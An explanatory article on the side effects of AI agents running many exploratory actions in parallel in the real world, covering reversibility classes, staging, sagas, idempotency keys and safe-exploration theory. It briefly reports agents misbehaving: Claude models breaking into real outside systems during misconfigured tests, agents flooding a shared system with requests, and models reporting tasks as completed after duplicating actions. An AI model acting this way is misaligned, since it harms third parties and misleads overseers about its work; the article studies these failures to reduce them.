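# Side Effects of Parallel Exploratory Actions Taken in the Real World

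## What parallel exploration is and why side effects add up

Parallel exploration means finding out what works by making many attempts at once and keeping those that succeed. A software agent, an AI system that takes actions toward a goal instead of only answering questions, may write five repairs for one bug and keep the one that passes the tests. An online shop may show different prices to different visitors and keep the price that earns most. The method saves time and often finds better answers than a single attempt would. Whether failed attempts have lasting effects depends on where they happen. An agent can delete a failed repair from a computer without trace, but it can't undo an email once someone has read it.

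### Terms and a running example

A small firm asks an agent to find out whether its newly designed product will sell. The agent considers sending 200 enquiry emails to shops, showing five different prices to 10,000 visitors to the firm's website, and placing 12 trial orders for components. Each email, price and order is a *branch*, one of several attempts that one or more agents make at the same time toward the same goal. The total of 217 branches is a poor guide to how many people they reach, because the five prices reach 10,000 people while the 12 orders reach at most 12 suppliers.

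All of these are *exploratory actions*, because the agent takes them at least partly to learn what happens. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines exploration more narrowly, as actions that look less than ideal on current information but teach the agent something about its environment. A price the firm suspects is too high fits that definition, but the trial orders fit it less well, since the firm may need the components anyway. The wider definition is more useful here because the email takes two minutes of a shopkeeper's time whatever the motives for sending it.

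A *side effect* is a change to the world that the task did not call for. The firm asked for information about demand, so interrupting 200 shopkeepers is a side effect, and so is a customer who paid £30 learning that a friend paid £24. Some side effects are welcome. A few shops, for example, may be glad to hear of the product. Amodei and colleagues use avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to other people's interests, so they see no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. But they expect side effects to be bad on average. The world already partly reflects what people want, so a change that ignores those wants is more likely to make things worse than better.

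The shopkeepers, visitors and suppliers are *third parties* because the agent's actions affect them, but they neither operate the agent nor set its task. An *irreversible action* is one after which nobody can restore the earlier state at acceptable cost. Cost is part of the definition because an action can become more expensive to undo over time. The firm may be able to cancel a component order for free within an hour and for a fee the next day, but once the supplier has cut the metal, cancelling may cost as much as the order.

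### Searching in a copy and searching in the world

Most of the engineering behind parallel exploration assumes that the agent works on a copy. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a file system that freezes the original files and gives each branch its own view of them. The system writes each branch's changes to a private layer. The first branch to succeed "commits", meaning the system copies its changes into the original and invalidates every other branch. A branch that fails "aborts", and the system discards its private layer. Creating a branch took less than 350 microseconds, and so did discarding one that had changed very little.

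When a failed attempt has so little consequence, it makes sense to try many approaches, even if most of them fail. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) contrasts the few long-lived branches that human developers create with the hundreds or thousands of short-lived ones that agents generate.

The gains from parallel exploration can be large. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes agents that learned to make toast. Four copies of one agent explored four environments together and scored 92.2 in 4.9 hours, while a single copy with a larger exploration budget scored 63.3 in 13.7 hours. Two copies of a different agent only matched the score of one, but took 9.2 hours instead of 14.2. The time savings therefore look more reliable than the gain in quality.

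Simulation also shapes what counts as success. In *DPEPO*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to carry out household tasks in four simulated copies of the same home at once. A run received a success reward of 1 if any copy reached the goal, and 0 otherwise. Their best model succeeded on 98.2% of these tasks. The training also discouraged the agent from repeating itself, but it did not penalize the agent for the state in which it left the unsuccessful copies. This is reasonable in a simulation because that state affects no one.

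None of this applies to actions that have effects outside the machine. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that their prototype does not undo network traffic when a branch aborts. They propose holding back all outward actions until one branch wins, then discarding those of the losing branches. That would work when the outward action comes at the end, as when a programmer publishes the repaired program, but it cannot work for the enquiry emails, because the agent learns nothing from an email until a shopkeeper has read it.

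Digital actions can have real-world side effects too. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report on AI agents, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) point out that purely digital actions can seriously damage people's welfare and rights, as online harassment does. Sending an email and editing a private file are both digital actions, but the email reaches a stranger.

### Side effects and safe exploration

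Researchers first treated side effects and exploration separately. Amodei and colleagues listed five practical problems in AI safety, including "avoiding side effects" and "safe exploration", and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot causes a side effect when it knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and it explores unsafely when it tries out ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

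The two accidents have different causes. The robot breaks the vase because the designer gave it an objective that covers only cleaning and so implies that nothing else in the room has value. Even a robot with perfect knowledge would still break it. The robot puts the mop in the outlet because it has not yet learned what outlets do, which can happen even if the designer got the objective right.

Taking many actions in parallel in the real world combines the two problems. Suppose the firm judges its agent by the best of 200 attempts. That objective ignores the effects of the other 199, much as the robot's objective ignored the vase. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of success reward, but in simulated kitchens rather than real shops. Because the agent is exploring, it also takes all 200 actions before it knows their consequences. Human review is only a partial safeguard. Amodei and colleagues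 worried that an agent might need to take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for a person to judge each one. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of 200 draft emails would need more than three hours to check a batch that the agent could send in seconds.

### Acting in parallel and acting in sequence

A firm could send its 200 emails one at a time and read each reply before writing the next. Or it could send them as a single *batch*, a set of actions that start together, before anyone knows the result of any of them. These approaches differ in four ways.

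A batch leaves behind more side effects from failed attempts than a sequence does, because a sequence can stop as soon as one attempt succeeds. If the firm wanted just one shop to stock the product, and one shop in ten would agree, an agent working in sequence would contact ten shops on average, while the batch contacts all 200. Side effects can also spoil later attempts. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for managing the files and data that agents change, calls for separate branches of that state so that the side effects of old plans do not disturb later ones. The firm cannot create a separate branch for a shopkeeper who was annoyed by the first email and now sees a second.

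More attempts also mean more chances of a serious error. Any of the emails might contain a false claim about the product or promise a delivery date the firm cannot meet. Sending all 200 emails one at a time would carry the same accumulated risk, but the firm could stop after any of the first 199.

The branches in a batch all act before any of them can learn from the others. Suppose an agent misreads the wholesale price when emailing 200 shops. If it sends the emails one at a time and the third shopkeeper queries the price, it can correct the remaining 197. If it sends them as a batch, all 200 shops already have the wrong figure. Zhang and colleagues make a related criticism of independent attempts at a task, which share no experience and tend to converge on similar choices. Their method lets the agent see results from the four copies as it goes along, so it acts without feedback for less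 time, but the actions within one step still go out together.

Finally, several branches may affect the same person or resource. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) contrasts research agents, which work on separate questions without affecting a shared environment, with coding agents, which edit the same files and can undo each other's work. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other means of coordinating, the agents flooded it with up to 30 automatic requests a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to only 117 accepted jobs. A single agent making requests at a modest rate would have caused no trouble. Similarly, one trial order for a scarce component is unremarkable, but 12 at once may use up the supplier's stock and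 mislead the firm about how hard the part is to get.

### The arithmetic of 200 branches

Suppose each email has a 0.5% chance of causing a harmful error, such as a quotation that the firm must honour at a loss. With 200 emails, the expected number of errors is 200 × 0.005 = 1. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one email doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the chance that every email is harmless is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. With ten emails, the chance of at least one error is about 5%, and with 139 it first exceeds 50%.

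Suppose instead that the branches all use the same model, instructions and product sheet, so that either all of them go wrong or none does. The chance of any error drops to 0.5%, but if there is one, the firm has 200 errors at once.

| | Independent branches | Copies that err together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one error | 63% | 0.5% |
| Average number of errors when there are any | 1.6 | 200 |
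| Standard deviation of the number of errors | 1.0 | 14.1 |

Which column is worse depends on how the harm grows with the number of errors. If a single error would ruin the firm, the copies are much safer. If the firm could fix one or two bad quotations with a phone call but could not survive 200, the copies are more dangerous, and the expected number of errors does not reflect this. Independent branches would produce five or more errors in only about one batch in 280.

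Real branches lie somewhere between the columns. If *n* is the number of branches, *p* the chance of an error in each and *ρ* the correlation between the errors of any two, the variance of the total number of errors is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. Because *ρ* is multiplied by *n* − 1, even a weak common cause greatly increases the variance when there are many branches. At a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 4.6.

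The available evidence puts AI agents some way toward the right-hand column. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The 0.77 figure should not go straight into the formula, because it measures forecasting errors rather than harmful emails. But an agent that opens 200 branches will usually open 200 copies of one model, which should be more alike than models from rival companies. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same programming project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic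 expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different backgrounds and contexts, but in the firm's batch of emails the context hardly varies beyond the name of the shop.

Correlation also determines how much the firm would gain by going slowly. Suppose the agent sends its emails one at a time, notices any harmful error before sending the next, and stops when it finds one. If errors are independent, the expected number of harmful errors falls from 1 to 0.63. If the branches are copies, it falls from 1 to 0.005, because the first email exposes any fault they share. A pause after the first attempt is therefore most useful when the branches are most alike, but this assumes that errors come to light promptly, and a bad quotation may not surface for weeks.

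### How many agents now run side by side

Two hundred branches is modest by 2026 standards. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, and that a growing number of its researchers ran four or more agents at once. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

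Some searches are far larger. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes roughly 10,000 agents, running concurrently, that settled a famous question about the equations of fluid motion about 88 hours after the first agents started. At the error rate of the enquiry emails, 10,000 branches would produce 50 harmful errors on average. The agents' failed attempts bothered nobody because they worked in isolation, under monitoring, and read a stored copy of the internet. Agents on the live internet lack this protection, and some have already sent people unwanted email or filled a wiki with edits.

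## Finding out which actions can be undone

A small firm can give its own agent some of the isolation that the Navier–Stokes agents had. It has no copies of 200 shopkeepers to practise on, but the agent can do much of the work that comes before an email without involving a shopkeeper. The firm should first find every branch, or part of a branch, that can run on a copy, and run it there. Then it can sort the remaining actions by whether anyone can undo them and how hard that would be.

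### Moving branches onto copies

*Forking* a database creates a copy, or branch, that starts out identical to the original and then changes separately. Like Wang and Zheng's file system, database services such as Neon avoid duplicating everything for every branch. They use "copy-on-write", in which branches share one set of stored data and the system copies a piece only when a branch changes it. A branch that alters ten customer records out of 100,000 therefore needs little extra space.

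Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) report in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches than humans and performed 50 times more rollbacks, or returns to a saved earlier state. They do not say how many agents or humans they counted. If both figures compare the same groups, agents rolled back about two and a half times as often per branch, as expected in a search that discards most of its attempts. They give the example of an airline that needs a new crew for a delayed flight. An agent can try many reassignments on separate branches, each involving dozens of database changes, before a person picks one, and pilots are not told about the rest.

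Databricks, which sells Neon, promotes it as a way to give every agent its own isolated copy of a database. Columbia DAPLab's *Branchable databases aren't ready for agentic workloads* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such databases and casts doubt on whether the technology can yet keep up with demand.

Forks let an agent try an action before anyone decides whether to keep it. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general procedure. While a slow, reliable model chooses the next action, a faster model predicts the choice, and the agent starts work on several predictions at once. Once the slow model has chosen, the agent keeps the branch that matches and discards the others. If none matches, it discards them all and takes the chosen action. The fast model predicted up to 55% of next actions correctly, which cut running time by up to 20%. In one test, a shopping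 assistant checks whether an item qualifies for return while the customer is still explaining the problem, so a wrong prediction wastes one database query.

Ye and colleagues state that this method assumes discarded branches have no effects that outsiders can see, or only effects that the agent can roll back. They say careless guessing does harm with actions such as deleting records and placing orders.

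Within that limit, the agent can still rehearse on a copy of the firm's website and customer database. It can write all 200 emails, compare every quoted price with the product sheet, run test purchases at each of the five prices, and fill in the 12 order forms without submitting them. If the rehearsal catches nine in ten of the harmful errors in the emails, and the errors are independent, the chance of sending at least one falls from 63% to about 10%. But the real emails will still interrupt just as many shopkeepers. The rehearsal also can't show whether shops want the product, because a model that plays the shopkeeper can only produce a guess.

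The firm also has to make sure that the copy can't affect anything outside it. A copy of the customer database contains real addresses, and if the copied system still holds the password to the firm's email account, a test message will reach a real customer. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The models' instructions had described the environment as a simulation.

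### Sorting the actions that remain

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's actions into four classes according to what it takes to reverse them:

- *Idempotent* actions, in their usage, leave the world unchanged. Reading a file and fetching a web page are examples.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse. For an action *a* there is another action *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves everything as it was. An agent can create a file and then delete it.
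- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a later action can bring the world to an acceptable state. An agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a booking for a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or only one that costs too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

The name of the first class is slightly misleading, because "idempotent" normally describes an action that has the same effect however many times someone repeats it. Setting a price to £24 is idempotent in that sense, but it changes the world.

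An action's class determines how much the firm loses if it changes its mind. It loses nothing on actions that changed nothing, and usually little on reversible ones. Compensable actions leave a loss that no planning can remove once the agent has acted, and after an irreversible action the firm may be unable to get what it now wants. This follows almost directly from the definitions. A better planner cannot unsend an email, as Zhai and colleagues point out, but the firm can limit such losses by changing the tools, for example by choosing a supplier that allows free cancellation, or by putting off the irreversible step.

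Zhai and colleagues also define a *reversibility ratio*, *ρ*, as the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They conclude that a run of *n* actions will include, on average, at least (1 − *ρ*)*n* with unavoidable side effects. That holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If the firm's agent has nine harmless tools and one that sends email, the ratio is 0.9, and the formula predicts at least 100 such actions in a run of 1,000, but the agent might send 200 emails or none.

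Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can issue a correction. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) lists it as irreversible, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. The disagreement is about whose interests count. Zhai and colleagues ask whether the outcome is acceptable under the user's revised instructions, so a correction can satisfy the user even though the recipient has now spent time on two emails instead of one. An email that someone has read should therefore be classed as irreversible when judging side effects on third parties.

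*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (Fareed, 2026) sets a stricter test for agents that start a step before they have the input it needs. However large the expected gain, an agent may do this only if the step has no side effects, if a corrected version would overwrite it instead of adding to it, or if its outward effect can wait in a queue until the agent knows that its guess about the input was right.

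The ban is absolute because Fareed's calculation of that gain counts only wasted computation as a loss. A guess is right with probability *P*. Success saves time worth *L* and failure wastes computation worth *C*, so the expected value is *PL* − (1 − *P*)*C*. With a 90% chance of saving 10 cents and a 10% chance of wasting 2 cents, the expected value is 8.8 cents, so the agent should go ahead. But if the step sends an email, a wrong guess also puts a wrong email in someone's inbox, which *C* doesn't include.

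Here is how the firm's actions fare under both schemes:

| Action | Reversibility class | Passes Fareed's test? | What remains after undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a shop's website | No change | Yes | At most a line in the shop's server log |
| Draft an email and leave it in the outbox | Reversible | Yes | Nothing |
| Send an email | Compensable for the firm, irreversible for the reader | No | The reader's lost time, and any false belief the correction misses |
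| Change a price before anyone visits the page | Reversible | Yes | Nothing |
| Show a price to visitors | Compensable for buyers, irreversible for people who left | No | Visitors' knowledge of the price |
| Fill in an order form without submitting it | Reversible | Yes | Nothing |
| Place an order and cancel before work starts | Compensable | No | Perhaps a fee, and the supplier's wasted effort |
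| Place an order and cancel after the supplier cuts the metal | Irreversible | No | Cut metal and a bill |

The two rows on prices show why the firm cannot classify an action by the software command alone. The same command sets the price in both rows, and the firm can restore the old price in seconds, but it cannot undo the fact that some visitors have seen the new one.

Applied strictly, Fareed's test would stop the firm from learning anything from shops, visitors or suppliers. Fareed wrote it for agents that guess ahead to save time, which can always wait for the real input instead. Waiting will never show the firm how shopkeepers respond. The firm can still use the test to identify the actions it may multiply freely, but it must decide separately how much risk is acceptable for sent emails, visible prices and placed orders.

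### Preparing, holding and releasing

*Staging* means doing every part of an action except the last step, the one that reaches someone else. Suppose the 12 trial orders are alternatives, each for the same part from a different supplier, and the firm needs only one of them. *Cordon* (2026) and *Atomix* (2026) describe systems that would handle this roughly as follows:

1. Each branch prepares its order in full. The system records any changes to the firm's own files in a form that it can reverse.
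2. The finished orders wait in a queue, and no supplier receives anything.
3. The system checks the queue as a whole. *Cordon* includes checks on where the information in each action came from, whether the agent has authority to act, and whether the waiting effects satisfy the task's constraints.
4. The system releases the chosen order and deletes the other 11.

Checking the orders together can reveal problems that don't show up in any single order. For example, twelve orders of £400 are each within a £500 limit per order, but together they commit the firm to £4,800.

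Staging has limits, though. *Atomix* works without changes to the tools only if every call passes through its adapters, so an agent that can reach a supplier another way could bypass the queue. Holding an action back may also affect other people. *Atomix* borrows partly from "try-confirm-cancel", a method in which a system first makes a reservation and later confirms or cancels it. If the agent reserves a scarce component from 12 suppliers, other buyers can't have those parts until it cancels 11 of the reservations.

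The most serious limit, which also applies to Wang and Zheng's proposal, is that the agent must be able to choose one option before releasing anything. It can choose among 12 quotations or five drafts of an email, but not among 200 shops that have yet to answer. For the shops, a queue only lets the agent send one email and hold the other 199 until a reply comes.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "premature externalization" for letting an effect reach the outside world before the agent knows whether it will keep it. This is an error if the policy requires losing branches to leave no trace, but not if the policy allows the agent to act now and compensate later. The firm therefore has to decide which policy applies to each kind of action.

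### Compensating transactions

The policy of acting now and compensating later comes from databases, where some jobs take too long for the system to hold back all their changes until the end. Zhai and colleagues trace the standard solution, the *saga*, to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. A saga splits a long job into steps, each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, usually in reverse order. Suppose the agent orders components, books a courier and then asks a shop to confirm a delivery date. If the shop declines, the agent cancels the courier and then the components.

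An agent does not always have to start over when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. In Zhai and colleagues' method, the agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and keeps everything before it. Over 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this matched the quality of starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

Sagas keep the firm's affairs in order, but they do not restore the earlier state of the world. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one payment, Li's benchmark still records a duplicate. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* describes a related problem, "phantom compensation", in which someone offsets an effect but an outside consequence of it remains. Suppose the second charge overdraws the customer's account. The firm may return the £30 the next morning, but the customer still owes the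 bank a fee, which the firm's saga does not cover.

Compensation can have its own side effects. If all 200 emails quote the wrong price and each takes two minutes to read, the shopkeepers lose 6 hours and 40 minutes in total. A correction that takes as long to read doubles that to 13 hours and 20 minutes. The agent also may not know whether compensation is due. If a payment request times out, the payment may or may not have gone through, and refunding a payment that never happened gives money away.

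So there is reason to question one part of *Speculative Actions*. Ye and colleagues accept refunds and replacements as repairs for wrong guesses, alongside forks and restored snapshots. This is reasonable if all that matters is the final result of the task, which is what they set out to preserve. It overlooks the customer who goes without the money in the meantime, and Fareed does not accept compensation as grounds for speculating at all. *Atomix* draws the line in a sensible place: it compensates for reversible effects that have already got out, but holds irreversible ones until the agent commits, because no saga can prevent an irreversible send. The firm should do likewise, and rely on refunds and apologies only where staging is impossible. (Contract law may limit its choices further.)

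### Duplicate effects after a rollback

A rollback restores the agent's records but not the outside world, and *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how this mismatch can cause a new side effect. Suppose the agent saves its progress with shop 47 marked "to do", emails the shop, and then crashes before recording this. The system restores the saved state, in which shop 47 is still "to do", and the agent emails the shop again, even though the rollback worked as intended. If the agent had placed an order instead, the crash might erase the order number, leaving the firm with a live order that the agent has no record of and cannot cancel.

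Recording the email before sending it does not solve the problem. If the agent crashes after marking shop 47 "done" but before sending, the shop never gets the email. Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record. Recovery repeated or skipped an effect in 90 workflows when the agent acted first, and in 93 when it recorded first. For messages, the figures were 29 and 30 out of 31.

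The experimenters caused a crash at the worst possible moment every time, so ordinary failure rates would be much lower. In 1,735 runs on standard benchmarks, Wu and colleagues found lost records of outside effects in only 2.3%. But few of those tasks had lasting effects on external services, so the figure is weak evidence about an agent whose job is to write to strangers.

Duplicates can also arise without a crash, when the agent sends a service a request and gets no reply. Li studied this in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine recent models. When an action had gone through and only the acknowledgement was missing, the six strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes, with rates from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. For example,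 the agent finds nothing in the sent folder and sends a second email, and then the first one goes out as well.

Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent duplicates unless the agent knows the longest time a request can spend in transit. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave 99% success. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave only 84%. The agents were also poor at noticing duplicates, and reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that produced one.

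A more reliable remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the agent attaches to a request so the service can recognize a repeat and ignore it. When Li let every service accept these keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

The design of the key matters even more with parallel branches. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and the approximate time. This works when one agent promptly repeats an identical request. But if two of the firm's branches write to the same shop, they may have different identities and will probably use different words, so their keys will differ and both emails will go out. The firm needs a key that identifies the purpose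 of the contact, such as "shop 47, first enquiry", and stays the same across all branches and retries. Li similarly suggests one fixed key for each intended action.

Some services don't accept keys, including the ordinary email service in Li's simulation, so the firm should keep its own record of outside actions where a rollback can't erase it. The agent writes a note before each email saying that it is about to contact the shop, and another afterwards saying that it has done so. If a crash leaves only the first note, the agent should treat the email as possibly sent. In *Quine*, Ke (2026) uses the term "rollback without amnesia" for the general principle that a system should be able to undo a failed branch's effects while keeping what the branch learned. The firm most needs to keep the list of people it has already contacted.

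When the record is unclear, the agent should not resend an email unless a person confirms that the first one never went out. Li's tasks require every action to happen exactly once, so a missing email counts as a failure just as a duplicate does. In exploration, a missing email does less harm than a duplicate. If the agent fails to contact one shop, the firm loses one answer out of 200, whereas a second email bothers someone who never asked for the first. Li's results offer some support for asking a person. When the strongest models had no way to check whether an action had gone through, they usually referred the matter to a human operator, and they duplicated 13% of actions. When they could check for themselves, they duplicated about 30%.

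### How common irreversible actions are

In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 998,481 tool calls, the requests an agent makes to read, write or send something. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 80% of all calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

These figures are rough. Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data. The researchers also could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and because the researchers sampled calls instead of whole tasks, jobs with long series of file edits are overrepresented. An agent that does market research probably takes a higher share of irreversible actions than one that repairs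 code.

Research on agents has produced few tools for recovering from mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 offered any form of rollback, including systems that merely correct a stored fact. According to the survey, undoing an outside effect such as a payment is rarer still.

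*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 38 commercial and open-source systems for running agents. It found that 34 documented some kind of rollback, but none offered a way to compensate for effects an agent had already had on outside systems. Of 15 public reports of rollback in real use, one described a full recovery. People mostly file such reports when something breaks, so one in 15 is not a success rate. Some of the failures bear directly on parallel work. For example, one user of the coding tool Kilo Code found that its "revert" command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

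The problem could be serious even if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, because that percentage depends on how much harmless work surrounds each irreversible action. Suppose the firm's agent makes 25,000 calls, of which 200, or 0.8%, send an email to a shopkeeper. The other 124 calls per email are harmless, such as reading the shop's website and checking drafts. If the agent prepares twice as thoroughly, the share falls to about 0.4%, but the same 200 shopkeepers receive an email. A count of calls also doesn't reflect how many people each call affects. A single call could start the price test on all 10,000 visitors, and it might well be classed as reversible because the firm can switch the test off. Anthropic itself warns that one error in a rare, high-risk action can have significant consequences.

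The objection is partly right, because the firm can concentrate its attention on irreversible actions if they are few and it can identify them in advance. Reviewing all 25,000 calls at a minute each would take a person more than 400 hours, while reviewing only the emails would take little more than three.

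## Deciding which untried actions are safe enough to try

A reviewer can catch a wrong price in the 200 emails but can't look up how shops will react, because the agent is sending the emails to find that out. This is the *safe exploration* problem, in which an agent must act to learn, but some errors leave it no second attempt. If the emails annoy enough shopkeepers, mail providers may start treating everything from the firm's address as spam, and the agent will learn that it wrote to too many shops only when it can no longer use that knowledge.

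### Why the usual guarantees assume recovery

Learning theorists measure how well an agent explores by its *regret*, the difference between what it earned and what a good strategy would have earned in the same time. The standard guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step approaches zero. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million, all equally serious. This is consistent with the guarantee because the error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, even though the total number of errors has grown tenfold.

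This is reassuring only if the agent can carry on after each error. If the tenth email gets the firm's address permanently blocked, the agent loses everything it would have earned from later emails, and its average regret never falls to zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with such guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour and see what works. Theorists usually assume that the agent can recover from the errors this causes. In the simplest models, actions have no permanent effect on the environment. In *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from rewards and its actions change the environment, theorists typically assume either that no action is irreversible or that the agent returns to a fresh start after each attempt.

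*Ergodicity* is the assumption that an agent can always get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, complain that researchers present it as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in practice. A robot helicopter, for example, can't recover from a crash on its own. Algorithms that rely on ergodicity often favour whatever is least understood. One of them, R-MAX, adds a bonus equal to the highest possible reward to any action whose results are not yet well understood. If the firm's agent worked this way, it would favour the emails whose effects were hardest to predict.

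### Staying where return is possible

Moldovan and Abbeel drop the assumption and require the agent to keep a way back. The agent starts from a home state *s*₀ and has a belief *β* about how the environment might work. It follows an exploration *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, until someone recalls it at a random time *T*. The exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which

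P(the agent gets back to *s*₀ from its state at time *T*) ≥ *δ*,

where the probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the environment. If *δ* is 0.98, the helicopter has at least a 98% chance of landing safely whenever the experimenters end the flight.

The definition applies to whole policies because the same action can belong to a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending partly on how often the agent repeats it. The firm's five-hundredth email to shops may do harm even if the first, with the same text, did not. An agent therefore can't make its search safe just by ruling out dangerous actions.

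The agent must also be able to find out how to undo an action. Suppose a supplier accepts cancellations by phone or through its website, but not both, and the firm doesn't know which. If trying the wrong method uses up the time before the deadline, cancellation is certainly possible, but the firm has only an even chance of achieving it. Averages can also mislead. If a supplier is equally likely to accept all cancellations or none, treating it as one that accepts half of all requests would lead the firm to conclude wrongly that it only had to keep asking.

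Deciding whether any *δ*-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so computing an exact answer is impractical for large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They replace the many possible environments with their average, then subtract a penalty for each action, which is larger when the agent is less certain of the action's result. The agent first works out its best chance of getting home from every state, then plans the most informative exploration that keeps this chance high enough. Any policy that meets the condition is safe, but the condition also rules out some safe policies. In a simple test on a grid, the penalty was about twice as large as it needed to be.

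They tested the method in a simulation of a rover on a real stretch of Martian terrain, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. With ordinary exploration, the rover got stuck this way and reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units. With the safety level *δ* set to 0.98, the reduction was 7,680 units, and at 0.70 it was 35,975. Caution helped the rover learn, up to a point, because a rover stuck in a crater learns nothing more. No policy reached a safety level of 1.

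The more actions are tried in parallel, the lower the chance that all of them are safe. If a firm places 12 component orders and has an independent 98% chance of being able to cancel each one, it has about a 78% chance of being able to cancel all of them.

The method also depends on which facts define the home state, and the mathematics can't determine which ones to include. If the state includes what shopkeepers have read, the agent can't return home after sending an email, so it isn't allowed to send any. If the state includes only the firm's bank balance and its standing with mail providers, the agent may send a great many.

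### Growing a set of safe actions

An agent that can't undo its actions can still explore by starting with actions it knows to be safe and gradually trying others close to them. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turns this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. The agent chooses among a finite set of options, each with an unknown average result *f*(*x*) that it can only measure with noise. It aims to find the best option, but must never choose one whose average result is below a threshold *h*.

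SafeOpt needs at least one option that is safe from the start. It also needs a limit, *L*, on how fast results can change from one option to the next: if two options are a distance *d* apart, their average results differ by at most *Ld*. From its measurements, the algorithm computes a lower bound ℓ(*x*) that the true result very probably exceeds. It then adds a new option *x*′ to the safe set if some option *x* already in the set satisfies

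ℓ(*x*) − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.

Even if results get worse as fast as they can between *x* and *x*′, the new option still meets the threshold. Within the safe set, SafeOpt identifies the options that might be best and those that might enlarge the set, then tries the one whose result is most uncertain. Each measurement can raise the lower bounds and so add more options to the safe set.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses in advance, every option the algorithm tries is safe and the algorithm eventually comes as close as desired to the best option it can reach. The proof assumes that the results vary smoothly and that the measurement noise is bounded. The best option the algorithm can reach may be worse than the best option overall. If the best price for the firm's product is £40 but every price from £30 to £35 would lose too many customers, an agent that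 starts at £24 and moves in small steps will never get to £40.

One test of SafeOpt used stored film ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. For a viewer who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four suggestions, starting with *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*, were all above the threshold. The first four suggestions from a standard algorithm with no safety rule included *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the viewer had rated below the threshold. Another test used recordings of electrical stimulation in rats with spinal injuries, where a bad setting can be painful. SafeOpt rarely made an unsafe choice in either test, but no viewer or rat was exposed to its choices.

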